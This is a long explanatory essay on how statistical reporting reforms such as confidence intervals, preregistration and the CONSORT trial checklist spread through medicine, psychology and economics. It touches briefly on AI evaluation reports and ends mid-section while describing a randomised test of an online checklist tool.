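# How statistical reporting reforms spread in medicine, psychology and economics, and what could raise standards in AI evaluation reports

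## What is a statistical reporting reform, and when can one say that it has spread?

A statistical reporting reform is an organised attempt to change what researchers tell their readers about a study, such as how uncertain the result is, how they ran the study, and what they had planned before they saw the data. Researchers can keep asking the same questions, often with the same methods. Medicine, psychology and economics have gone through several such reforms since the 1980s, in response to much the same complaints. Readers mistake an uncertain result for a firm one, or an inconclusive result for proof of no effect, and authors decide what to publish after seeing the results.

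### One small trial

Suppose researchers give a treatment to 100 patients and leave 100 similar patients untreated. Thirty of the treated patients improve, compared with 20 of the untreated, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the researchers reported only this difference, readers would learn the size of the apparent benefit but not how much of it might be due to chance. The researchers might have found a difference of 4 or 15 points with another 200 patients from the same population.

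The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For two separate groups it comes from the two proportions and the group sizes:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.061

That is about 6 points, which is large for an estimate of 10. Few readers will use a standard error reported alone, though, and researchers have more often reported a p value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's official position, informally defines a p value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The model usually includes a "null hypothesis" that the treatment makes no difference. If that were true, a gap of 10 points or more in either direction would still occur in about one such trial in ten, so p is about 0.10. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically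 significant" when p is 0.05 or less, so this one is "not significant".

The result does not show that the treatment is ineffective, though many readers would draw that conclusion. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a similar real trial, which compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, although their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

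A confidence interval makes this obvious. In the example, it extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −2 to 22 points. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes such an interval as the range of effect sizes that give a p value above 0.05 when each is tested. So the data fit both a treatment that does slight harm and one that more than doubles the share of patients who improve, and the trial was too small to distinguish between them.

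A reader who sees only the p value also can't tell how large the benefit is. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same improvement rates of 30% and 20%, the estimated benefit is still 10 points, but the interval narrows to about 6 to 14 points and p drops below one in a million. With 10,000 in each group and rates of 21.5% and 20%, p is about 0.009 and the interval runs from 0.4 to 2.6 points. Anyone who ranked treatments by p value would put this tiny benefit well ahead of the possibly large one in the small trial.

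The interval is also easily misread. The "95%" means that over many repeated trials, about 95% of the intervals would cover the true difference, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation held. It is not the probability that this particular interval covers it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and about 2% recognised all six as false. One of the six was that "we can be 95% confident" that the true value lies inside. The psychologist Geoff Cumming, a leading advocate of intervals, explains them in almost those words in the Association for Psychological Science's *There's Life Beyond .05*, so even reformers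 disagree about the correct reading.

Intervals do seem to lead people to make the worse mistake, reading a non-significant result as "no effect", less often. In the same review, 39% of Australian students made this mistake when they saw the result as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as an interval.

Neither the p value nor the interval protects against selective reporting, which means choosing what to publish by how it turned out. Suppose the researchers recorded five outcomes (improvement, pain, sleep, days off work and visits to the doctor). If the treatment did nothing and the outcomes were unrelated to one another, the chance of at least one reaching p ≤ 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 outcomes it would be 64%. If the researchers published only an outcome that reached this threshold, its p value would be correctly calculated but mean almost nothing,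 and the matching interval would exclude zero just as misleadingly. Wasserstein and Lazar therefore want researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every analysis they ran, which readers cannot work out from the published result.

The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluation reports, in which AI developers and outside testers describe how a model did on tests of capability or safety. Many of the figures in these reports are benchmark scores, the share of a set of questions that the model answered correctly. If one regards the questions as a sample from the many that the test's makers could have written, a model with 80 right answers out of 100 has a standard error of 4 points and an interval from about 72 to 88. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models so that researchers can state how precise their evaluations are. Testers can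 also report selectively, by trying several benchmarks or settings and publishing the most flattering result. When the test is for a dangerous ability, a finding of "no significant difference" can reassure people without good reason.

### What the reformers ask for

The most direct remedy is to report uncertainty by printing the estimate with its interval and discussing both. Editors and professional bodies have written this into their rules, some more firmly than others. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* quotes two such rules from 2010. In its manual, the American Psychological Association called effect sizes and confidence intervals "minimum expectations" for its journals, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asked for indicators of uncertainty "when possible".

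An interval is of little use to a reader who cannot tell how the researchers produced the data, for example whether they assigned patients at random and how many dropped out of each group. A reporting checklist lists the details of this kind that a paper must state. The best known is CONSORT, which covers randomised trials. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* describes the aim as the minimum information needed for a reader to understand the paper, a researcher to replicate the study, a doctor to use it in a decision and a reviewer to include it in a systematic review.

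The remedy for selective reporting is to state plans in advance. In medicine, this is called trial registration, a public, dated record of a trial and its main outcomes, made before the trial begins. In psychology, it is called preregistration, a public, dated statement of hypotheses and methods made before anyone sees the data. Economists more often write a pre-analysis plan, which sets out exactly how they will analyse the data. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the study before the results exist, so neither author nor editor can choose what to publish based on the results. If the researchers in the example had named "improvement" as their main outcome beforehand, a reader could see at once if the paper led with sleep instead.

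People use terms like "preregistration" loosely. *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026) updates the Transparency and Openness Promotion Guidelines, a framework for journal policies whose first version drew more than 5,000 signatories. It drops "preregistration" as a single standard because the term had come to cover registering a study, sharing its protocol and sharing its analysis plan, and a researcher can do any of these without the others.

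Data and code sharing developed alongside these reforms. With the shared files, other people can recompute the 10 points or count how many outcomes the researchers recorded.

### Who can change how others report

A lever is a means by which someone can change how other people report. Different people hold different ones.

| Lever | Who holds it | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Journal rule | Editors and publishers | The instructions to authors require a confidence interval |
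| Check before publication | Reviewers, journal staff, outside certifiers | Someone confirms that registration came before the first patient |
| Grant condition | Public and private funders | A grant obliges the researcher to share the data |
| Law | Legislatures and regulators | A sponsor has a legal duty to register a trial |
| Tools and defaults | Software makers, operators of registries | A program prints the interval without being asked |
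| Teaching | Universities, textbook authors, learned societies | A methods course starts from estimates and intervals |
| Reward | Journals, universities, learned societies | A promotion committee gives credit for open data |

A journal can endorse, mandate or verify a practice, in increasing order of strictness. Endorsing means recommending the practice without checking whether authors follow it. Mandating means requiring it, with or without enforcement. Verifying means that someone other than the author checks the work before publication and can hold it back. Grant and colleagues use three similar levels for most of their standards. At the first, researchers disclose whether they did something; at the second, they do it and cite the result; at the third, an independent party certifies that they did it properly. They add that certification requires the most resources.

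One influential view is that methods of reform work in a certain order. Brian Nosek, who cofounded the nonprofit Center for Open Science, wants reformers to make a better practice possible, then easy, expected, rewarding and finally required, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Open Science*. The Center for Open Science's *strategy for culture change* explains that most researchers already approve of openness, but they compete for jobs with publications, and journals prefer results that are new, positive and tidy. Training and exhortation don't change that competition, and a rule that arrives before there is a usable registry will mostly irritate researchers.

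This is plausible, and it fits a puzzle that the statistician George Cobb posted to a discussion forum in 2014, as retold by Wasserstein and Lazar. Colleges teach the 0.05 cut-off because scientists and journal editors use it, and scientists use it because colleges taught it to them. This makes it hard for a teacher or an editor to change the practice alone. But the order of steps is a strategy, and showing that it is the right one would require comparing reforms.

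### Four stages

Has a reform spread? That depends on what one counts, and there are at least four candidates:

1. A rule exists.
2. Authors include the item.
3. The item is adequate: correct, complete and put to use in interpreting the result.
4. Published conclusions become more reliable.

A reform's success at one stage is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. For example, medical editors asked for confidence intervals, and *The null hypothesis significance test in health sciences research (1995-2006)* examined 869 articles and found that the share with p values but no intervals fell from about 41% to 21% over the period. Yet most articles in clinical journals ignored the recommendation altogether, compared with only about one in six in public health and epidemiology. The recommendation was the same for everyone, so something else must explain the difference.

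Authors also sometimes include an item that no rule requires, which makes it easier to see what inclusion alone achieves. The methods blog Data Colada noticed that the standard program for one kind of analysis in psychology reports intervals instead of p values, and looked up ten recent articles that cited it. All ten used the interval only to check whether it contained zero. None discussed the size or precision of the effect, and one concluded that there was no effect even though its interval included large ones. This is a very small sample, but *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance*, a larger survey of a veterinary journal, found a similar pattern. In 61% of the discussion sections that reported intervals, authors treated at least some of them as significance tests.

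This is superficial compliance, in which the required item appears but does not affect how anyone interprets the result. A paper on the small trial would do this if it printed "−2 to 22" and then stated that the treatment had no effect. Lytsy and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much is lost. Published researchers compared two studies presented with intervals. Among those who interpreted the intervals without reference to significance, 94.7% correctly saw that the two studies agreed, compared with 40% of those who referred to significance.

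Researchers can comply with any kind of reform without serving its purpose. They can register a trial after it has ended, write a plan so vague that any analysis fits it, tick a checklist item that the paper never addresses, or deposit a data file whose columns nobody else can identify. Grant and colleagues worry about such "performative" compliance. The Center for Open Science has withdrawn the TOP Factor, which scored journals by their policies. Even a perfectly reliable score of that kind would have measured only the first stage of a reform's spread.

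Reporting an item adequately does not necessarily improve the science. A trial that is too small remains too small however well it is reported, and Grant and colleagues say that researchers can conduct weak research transparently. Conclusions improve only if someone acts on the better report. A reader might discount the claim, an editor might reject it, or a reviewer might combine the trial with others. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, of which only five had shown a significant effect. Combined, the 24 trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, which doctors had been slow to appreciate because most of the individual trials looked negative.

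Sociologists of organisations call such gaps "decoupling". In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish the familiar kind, in which an organisation adopts a policy but carries on as before, from a second kind, in which it follows the policy faithfully but the policy does not serve its purpose. The second kind is harder to detect because the organisation passes every compliance inspection.

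Researchers have also studied this gap the least. Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025), in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, found 105 studies of attempts to make research more reproducible. Only 15 directly measured whether other people could reproduce or replicate the results. The other 90 measured something that might make this easier, such as data sharing or fuller reporting. Journals or publishers carried out the intervention in 63 of the studies, and a government did so in only one.

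## Why did confidence intervals become routine in medicine but not in psychology?

In 1977, only 4% of the papers in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) that used statistics gave a confidence interval. By 1994 it was 62%, according to a review cited in *Statistics with Confidence* (Altman, Machin and colleagues, 2000). Psychologists had started criticising significance tests earlier than doctors, and wrote a great deal about it, yet only 11% of articles in ten leading psychology journals gave an interval in 2005–06. The fields differed mostly in how often authors reported intervals, because authors in both fields rarely discussed the ones they reported.

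### Medical editors change their rules

Medicine adopted significance tests fairly late. Fidler (2006) reports in *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?* that 18% of articles in three leading journals used them in 1950 and 51% in 1970. Doctors faced many new antibiotics and steroids, and advocates of randomised trials wanted a faster and less biased way to judge a drug than asking eminent physicians. By the mid-1960s, some researchers worried that their colleagues relied too much on the tests and let statisticians decide what an experiment had shown.

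In 1986 the statisticians Martin Gardner and Douglas Altman argued in the BMJ that medical researchers usually want to know how large a difference is, and that sorting results into "significant" and "non-significant" distracts them from this. Altman and colleagues give an example with two groups of 80 patients, where the percentages who improved differ by 20 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 34. The middle half of that interval, from 13 to 27, is a 67% confidence interval, so values near the centre have more support than values near the ends. A difference of 5 points, just outside the 95% interval, fits the data less well than the values inside it, but the data don't rule it out.

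The BMJ began to expect confidence intervals from its authors, and the *Lancet*, the *Medical Journal of Australia*, the *American Journal of Public Health* and the *British Heart Journal* did the same within about two years. In 1988 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a mild passage on statistics to its shared requirements for manuscripts. The passage asked for intervals or something similar "when possible" and told authors to avoid "sole reliance" on tests. Bailar and Mosteller (1988), who explained the new passage to authors, even wanted exact p values, partly so that other researchers could combine the results of several studies. Their main argument was that reporting only a p value loses information, because a reader can often calculate the p value from the means, standard deviations and sample sizes but cannot recover any of these from the p value.

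More than 500 journals eventually agreed to use the shared requirements, though many seem to have paid little attention to the part on statistics. In 1993 Altman read the instructions to authors of 135 leading journals. About half mentioned the shared requirements, and only 19 mentioned confidence intervals. Ten years later Altman and Schriger checked 166 medical journals and found that fewer than half gave authors any information on statistical methods.

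Gardner and Altman had also noticed that most statistics textbooks did not explain how to calculate the intervals that editors now wanted. In 1989 they collected the BMJ's articles on the subject in a book. Gardner, his son Stephen and Paul Winter wrote an accompanying program, Confidence Interval Analysis, to do the calculations.

### Rothman's two journals

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman was stricter than any of these editors. He became an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1984, and when he invited authors by letter to revise their papers, he told them to remove every reference to hypothesis testing and statistical significance. Fidler's research group later examined 594 articles the journal published between 1982 and 2000. The share relying on p values alone fell from 63% to about 5%, with nearly all of the drop occurring by 1986. The share reporting confidence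 intervals rose from 10% to 54%.

Sole reliance on p values fell by 58 percentage points, but the use of confidence intervals rose by only 44. Some authors seem to have removed their p values without replacing them, unless the journal had also begun to publish more papers that needed neither.

Rothman founded the journal *Epidemiology* in 1990 and later told prospective authors that they would improve their chances by leaving significance tests out. Fidler's group examined 110 of its articles, from 1990 and 2000. Among those from 2000, more than 90% gave confidence intervals and none gave a p value. Altman noticed that the journal's formal guidelines for authors did not mention the policy, and a 1997 editorial there called a complete ban too dogmatic. Authors evidently knew what the editor wanted anyway. Some of them probably chose the journal because they already agreed with Rothman, so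 its record is a poor guide to what the same policy would do elsewhere.

Rothman had called significance testing "a clumsy substitute for thought", and by that standard the reform achieved little. Very few authors at either journal referred to their intervals when they discussed their results. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* found that 78% of articles in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2011 gave an interval. At most 3% of those articles discussed one, even though the survey counted any comment as discussion.

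Authors sometimes have a good reason not to interpret an interval they report. They may have given one for each group's result instead of one for the difference, and comparing two such intervals by eye is misleading. In the earlier trial example, 30% of treated patients improved and 20% of untreated ones. With 200 patients in each group, the separate intervals run from about 24% to 36% and from 14% to 26%. A reader might see no clear difference because these intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points, which excludes zero. Such cases can't be the main explanation, though, because when Altman refereed 100 papers for the BMJ, 59 gave intervals and only 8 of those used them inappropriately.

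### Psychology, one editor at a time

Psychologists adopted significance tests earlier and more completely than doctors did. By 1955–56, more than 80% of articles in four leading psychology journals reported them. Fidler reports that 98% of empirical articles in ten leading psychology journals used significance tests in 2003. That year, about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals gave confidence intervals.

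Geoffrey Loftus, who edited *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997, strongly encouraged authors to replace significance tests with figures that had error bars, which show the uncertainty around each plotted value. Among 696 articles from before, during and after his editorship, the share with such figures rose to 47% under Loftus and then declined. Nearly all the articles still used significance tests, and authors rarely used the error bars to interpret their results. In an e-mail survey, authors whose papers Loftus had accepted expressed some support for the policy but also loyalty to the usual methods.

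Loftus also faced a technical difficulty, because psychologists often test the same people under several conditions. Suppose some people are fast and others slow, but everyone slows down by about 30 milliseconds when distracted. The effect is consistent, yet ordinary error bars around the two averages will be wide, because they reflect how much people differ from one another. Morrison and Weaver, in *Exactly how many p values is a picture worth?*, objected that no single standard error is appropriate in some of these designs, and that figures should therefore supplement tests rather than replace them. Loftus helped to develop special intervals for such experiments, but authors had to learn how to use them.

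Philip Kendall tried to change reporting at the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* in the late 1990s, but Fidler judged that he too had little success. Even in clinical psychology, which is close to medicine, researchers rarely interpreted confidence intervals. *The value of RCT evidence depends on the quality of statistical analysis* (Faulkner, Fidler and Cumming, 2008) examined 193 randomised trials of psychological therapies from 1999 to 2003. Of these, 99% used significance tests and 2% interpreted a confidence interval. The same researchers surveyed the trials' authors by e-mail, and the 42 who replied considered it very important to know the size of an effect.

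The American Psychological Association was better placed than any single editor, because authors across the field follow its publication manual. In 1999, a task force it had appointed in 1996 asked authors to always report effect sizes (how large a difference or relationship is) for their main outcomes. The association first recommended confidence intervals in its 2001 manual, although Fidler (2002), in *The fifth edition of the APA Publication Manual*, identified several deficiencies in that edition. By 2010 the association was telling authors to base their interpretation on estimates and intervals wherever possible.

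Reporting in psychology changed slowly. Between 1998 and 2005–06, the share of articles with confidence intervals in the ten leading journals rose from 4% to 11%, and the share with error bars in a figure rose from 11% to 38%. *Statistical Reform in Psychology* took these results as a sign that reform might be paying off. That seems generous, because error bars often show one standard error on either side, which makes a roughly 68% interval, and an author can add them without discussing precision.

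Even when journals required authors to follow the association's recommendations, confidence intervals could remain rare. In *Neuropsychology*, one such journal, 61% of articles in 2011 gave an effect size but only 9% gave a confidence interval. *Reporting Practices and Use of Quantitative Methods in Canadian Journal Articles* describes much the same pattern in Canadian psychology. Part of the reason may be mathematical. Psychologists often divide a difference by the standard deviation to compare results from different scales, and calculating a confidence interval for that ratio requires a less familiar method than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors.

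Psychologists did accept at least one new statistic. In 2005 *Psychological Science* endorsed p-rep, which was supposed to estimate the chance that a repeat of the study would find an effect in the same direction. Most authors in the journal adopted it, then abandoned it a few years later after heavy criticism. Anyone with a p value could quickly convert it to p-rep without thinking about how large the effect was.

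The same journal made a more serious attempt in January 2014, when its editor, Eric Eich, invited authors to use effect sizes, intervals and meta-analysis (the statistical combination of several studies). It also published a tutorial by Geoff Cumming. *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* (Giofrè, Cumming and colleagues, 2017) reports that intervals appeared in 28% of the journal's articles in 2013 and 70% in 2015. The comparison journal, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, changed much less. Cumming had a stake in the outcome, but the rise is too large to dismiss. It shows that psychologists will print intervals when a leading journal asks for them and explains how.

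Significance tests remained extremely common in both journals. In a follow-up, Giofrè, Boedker and colleagues (2022) examined the same journals for 2016 to 2020. They found that most practices had improved, but the interpretation of confidence intervals was among the exceptions.

Learned societies can also act for several journals at once. In November 2012, about fifteen years after Loftus had left *Memory & Cognition*, its publisher, the Psychonomic Society, adopted statistical guidelines for all its journals. *Meeting the challenge of the Psychonomic Society's 2012 Guidelines on Statistical Issues* (Morris and Fritz, 2017) compared articles the society published in 2013 and 2015 and reported some success, with room for improvement.

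### Economics and its stars

Economists already printed a standard error in brackets under each estimate in their tables, from which readers could work out an interval, so they argued instead about how to interpret the results. Critics such as Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak complained that their colleagues looked for the asterisks that mark significant results and did not ask whether the effects were large enough to matter.

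The American Economic Association now instructs authors to leave out the asterisks and report the standard errors. This changes what a reader notices first but not the information in the table, since the asterisks only summarised the estimates and standard errors already there. A reader who wants to sort results by significance can divide each estimate by its standard error and look for ratios above 2.

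### The dispute over banning p values

Uri Simonsohn, one of the psychologists behind Data Colada, doubted that replacing p values with confidence intervals would help, and argued in *Confidence Intervals Don't Change How We Think about Data* (2014) that it could make things worse. An author who checks only whether the interval contains zero will treat p values of 0.049 and 0.0002 as the same result. The ten articles in which authors did this all used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate step. Simonsohn thinks the size of an effect matters for its own sake in mediation analysis, unlike in other laboratory research. If an upsetting film makes people serve a stranger more hot sauce, the number of grams they pour is of little interest, but psychologists do want to know how much of the effect runs through anger. None of the ten articles discussed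 how much of the effect ran through the intermediate step.

Altman answered this kind of complaint by arguing that a printed interval at least lets readers interpret the result better than the author did. Readers can usually calculate the p value too, because they can work out the estimate and its standard error from the interval. The loss Simonsohn describes is real, but it occurs in the author's reasoning, and a careful reader can correct it.

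In 2015 the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned both p values and confidence intervals. Lakens, in *Averting journal editors from making fools of themselves*, cites an analysis by Fricker and colleagues of articles the journal published after the ban. According to Lakens's summary, authors made claims that were much more likely to be wrong than before the ban, without making this clear to readers. This is a good argument against the ban but a much weaker one against confidence intervals, because the journal had banned those too.

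Lakens, a psychologist, made a more general objection in response to a group of physiotherapy editors who wanted estimates instead of tests. The editors advised authors to call a treatment worthwhile if its whole confidence interval lay above the smallest benefit patients would consider worth the trouble. Lakens pointed out that this is a significance test with the threshold moved away from zero. In his view, whether an effect exists is a separate question from how large it is, and researchers can use an estimate to answer only the second.

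He also asked what would happen to corrections for multiple tests. Suppose a team measures five unrelated outcomes. It can keep its overall chance of a false alarm near 5% by requiring p ≤ 0.01 for each, which gives 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. A journal that discourages tests would have to decide whether to ask this team for 99% intervals. If it accepts 95% intervals and readers still check whether they include zero, the overall chance of a false alarm goes back up to 23%.

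Many reformers never wanted to ban significance tests. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience*, which set out a journal policy in 2019, explicitly allows tests alongside intervals. Under the policy, authors should preferably use tests that can also show that an effect is negligible, and should not mindlessly check whether an interval contains zero. The paper favors intervals because they usually convey whatever a test would. This is fair for a single comparison, but researchers reporting five outcomes still have to choose how wide the intervals should be.

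Lakens also thinks people misread intervals at least as much as p values. The evidence is against him, since Lytsy and colleagues concluded from their review that people make fewer inference mistakes with intervals, though still many. Overall, this supports asking for intervals alongside tests and gives little support to forbidding either.

### Explanations for the difference

One common explanation, which has some merit, is that medical editors acted together while psychology's reformers acted alone. Authors who disliked Rothman's letter in 1986 would have found the BMJ and the *Lancet* also moving toward confidence intervals, but psychologists who disliked Loftus's policy could send their next paper to almost any other journal. Intervals kept spreading in the *American Journal of Public Health* after Rothman left, while the changes at *Memory & Cognition* faded after Loftus's departure.

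But a shared rule was not enough in medicine. Of 370 papers published in the *American Journal of Physiology* in 1996, only one reported confidence intervals. In 1993, 16% of papers in two radiology journals reported them, compared with 52% in the BMJ. A rule was not always necessary, either. In the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, the use of intervals roughly doubled between 1980 and 1990, to 70%, although no editor had told authors to use them. Epidemiologists were apparently moving towards intervals anyway, so Rothman's policies probably had less effect than the figures from his own journals suggest.

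Enforcement must have mattered too. Rothman gave instructions to authors who were revising their papers and wanted him to accept them, while Loftus mostly encouraged authors. The BMJ had statisticians such as Altman among its referees. Yet more than a third of its statistical papers in 1994 had no confidence interval, although the journal required one, and we can't tell from the figures how much influence the referees had apart from the rule.

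Doctors also got practical help sooner. Fidler and Cumming (2007), in *Lessons learned from statistical reform efforts in other disciplines*, stress the need for articles, books and software that show researchers how to use a recommended method. Medicine had Gardner and Altman's book and program by 1989, but psychologists had no comparable textbooks until the early 2000s. Training was also poor. Fidler reports that when 180 Australian psychology and ecology students chose a description of a confidence interval from a list, 22% chose correctly, and that 73% wrongly believed a 90% interval is wider than a 95% interval from the same data. The 2014 rules at *Psychological Science*, which came with a tutorial, fit this explanation well.

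Meta-analysis probably helped confidence intervals spread in medicine, since combining trials requires each trial's estimate and standard error. But psychologists were doing meta-analyses too. In the Association for Psychological Science article on the 2014 rules, Cumming recalls that many reformers hoped this would reduce reliance on significance tests, but that it didn't.

The difference seems to depend mostly on whether anyone needs to know the size of the effect. A doctor choosing a drug wants to know whether it saves two lives in a hundred or ten. Simonsohn points out that psychologists' theories rarely predict how large an effect should be, that an effect's size in the laboratory is a poor guide to its importance outside, and that measuring it with even moderate precision would take samples too big for most laboratories. An interval then mainly shows how imprecise the estimate is. The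 psychologist Jacob Cohen suspected that colleagues left intervals out because they were "so embarrassingly large".

This would also explain why the use of intervals doesn't divide neatly between medicine and psychology. Physiologists, who do laboratory experiments, behaved much like psychologists. In 2011, among studies of people on medical and psychological subjects, 93% of those in the *Lancet* gave an interval, compared with 9% of those in the *Nature* journals. The therapy trials that Faulkner and colleagues examined are harder to explain this way. Their readers also have to choose treatments, and the researchers who replied cared about the size of effects, but almost none of the papers interpreted an interval. Habit may account for much of this, since those researchers had trained in a field where nearly everyone used significance tests.

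## Do reporting checklists make papers more complete?

Hundreds of journals have endorsed CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), the checklist for randomised trials, and trial reports in those journals are somewhat more complete than reports elsewhere. But in randomised tests, asking authors to fill in a checklist made little difference. The clearest improvement came when someone compared the checklist with the paper and told the authors what was missing.

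### From one checklist to hundreds

Two initiatives in 1994 led to the first CONSORT checklist, which a group of trialists, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors published in 1996. Revisions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The latest drew on a survey of 317 people, most of them specialists in research methods, and a two-day meeting of 30 experts (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 statement*). The checklist now has 30 items, five more than in 2010, and comes with a diagram showing how many patients dropped out at each stage.

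One checklist item covers who generated the random sequence that assigned patients to treatments, and how. Another covers "allocation concealment", the steps that kept this sequence hidden until each patient had joined a group. A doctor who knows that the next patient enrolled will get the new drug might hold back a very ill patient until a place in the other group comes up, which would make the drug look better than it is. Randomizing the sequence doesn't prevent this if the doctor can see it. Numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes can prevent it, and so can a central telephone line that gives out one assignment at a time. Concealment differs from blinding, which keeps people unaware of the treatment after assignment. Researchers can conceal upcoming assignments even in a trial of surgery, where the surgeon can't be blinded.

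Under CONSORT, authors should also report the estimated effect for each main outcome with its precision, "such as 95% confidence interval". For yes-or-no outcomes, they should give both the absolute and the relative effect. In the small trial described earlier, the absolute effect would be a gain of 10 percentage points, and the relative effect would be an improvement rate 1.5 times as high.

Before CONSORT, and for a long time afterwards, many authors left out details such as how they had randomised patients. *Helping editors, peer reviewers and authors improve the clarity, completeness and transparency* cites a survey of 122 trials of treatments for depression, of which only one gave any such details. It also cites evidence that trials with inadequate reports of randomisation give estimates biased by about 20%, presumably because some of the researchers who didn't describe a proper procedure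 hadn't followed one.

CONSORT mainly suits trials that assign individual patients to one of two groups. Its developers and others have added extensions for other designs, such as trials that assign whole clinics, and for particular treatments, such as acupuncture. Researchers in other areas wrote their own checklists, including STROBE for observational studies and PRISMA for systematic reviews. In 2006 a British-funded project began to map these efforts with 27 people from 10 countries, including guideline developers, editors, reviewers and funders. *Strategies to improve the quality of reporting nursing research* describes how in 2008 this project became the EQUATOR Network, which later opened four national centres to promote good reporting. By 2022 the network listed 468 guidelines, according to *Ten simple rules for good research practice*. Having so many helps someone with an unusual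 study, but it also makes it easy for authors to pick the wrong one.

### Journals that endorsed CONSORT

*Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* reports that more than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by 2016, typically with a sentence in their instructions to authors. The main study of whether endorsement made reporting more complete is *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, and compared trials in endorsing journals with trials in other journals, and trials in the same journals before and after endorsement.

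Each comparison covered 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about who was blinded, and a total score. Most results are relative risks, meaning the share of trials in endorsing journals that adequately reported an item, divided by the share in other journals. A figure above 1 means that trials in endorsing journals adequately reported the item more often.

| What authors had to report | Relative risk | 99% confidence interval |
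|---|---|---|
| How they concealed the allocation | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How they chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| The scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |

Of the 27 outcomes, 25 favoured the endorsing journals, five of them significantly at the 1% level. The largest differences were in technical details that an author might not think to mention. Reporting in the endorsing journals was still poor. According to Cochrane's *CONsolidated Standards Of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*, a summary of the same review, 45% of their trials adequately described allocation concealment, compared with 22% elsewhere.

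None of these evaluations was randomised, so the differences may have other causes. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also attract better-trained authors or employ more statisticians. Comparing the same journals before and after endorsement avoids some of this problem, but reporting may have been improving everywhere in the meantime. Only eleven evaluations made that comparison, and for 15 of the 27 outcomes, fewer than five of them had data. Only four of the 53 publications in the review adjusted for other possible explanations. Three of the review's five authors, including Altman, led the development of CONSORT, though they were fairly cautious about the result and used 99% intervals because many of the studies were weak. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* reports that a later review of nine other guidelines was inconclusive. The 2025 CONSORT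 statement itself says of the Cochrane findings that "a causal effect cannot be proven".

Turner and colleagues also argued that endorsement had been a weak intervention. They counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it had praised the checklist in an editorial, recommended it to authors, or required a completed copy with each manuscript. They could rarely find out whether editors checked compliance, and they concluded that journals were not sending authors a clear message. A stricter policy could therefore have a larger effect than they estimated. The effect could also be smaller, if endorsing journals already published more complete papers before endorsing the checklist.

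### Asking authors to fill in a checklist

The largest randomised experiment tested ARRIVE, a 2010 checklist for animal research that many journals had endorsed without much effect. Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. In one group, authors received an email saying that before their paper could proceed, they had to complete the checklist and give the page on which each item appeared. If no checklist arrived, the journal asked once more and then let the paper proceed anyway, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. The other group went through the usual process.

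Trained assessors who did not know which group each paper was in examined the 672 papers that the journal accepted. None met all 38 parts of the checklist. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts if its authors had received the request and 36.8% if they had not. Only the description of how the animals were kept (light, temperature, food and so on) clearly improved, from 52% of papers without the request to 74% with it. These details are easy to add at the last minute, and they matter less for judging bias than whether the person measuring the results knew which animals had been treated.

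The request may have helped slightly more than this suggests. The researchers designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, and used a strict threshold for significance because they made 38 comparisons, so it could have missed small improvements. Of the 38 parts, 29 were at least slightly more common in the checklist group. One part combined randomisation with blinding. When the researchers separated the two, 42% of papers in the checklist group reported whether they had used randomisation, compared with 29% of the others, while the reporting of blinding was the same in both groups, at 19%. The 95% interval for the difference in randomisation reporting runs from about 5 to 20 percentage points, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. The overall effect was small at best, and manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial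 office instead of six.

Perhaps the checklist was too general. WebCONSORT, an online tool, asked authors about their trial's design and produced a checklist with only the relevant items from CONSORT and its extensions. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested it at 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require a completed checklist. Authors revising their manuscripts followed a link, and the website randomly gave them either the tailored checklist or only a tool for drawing the patient flow diagram.

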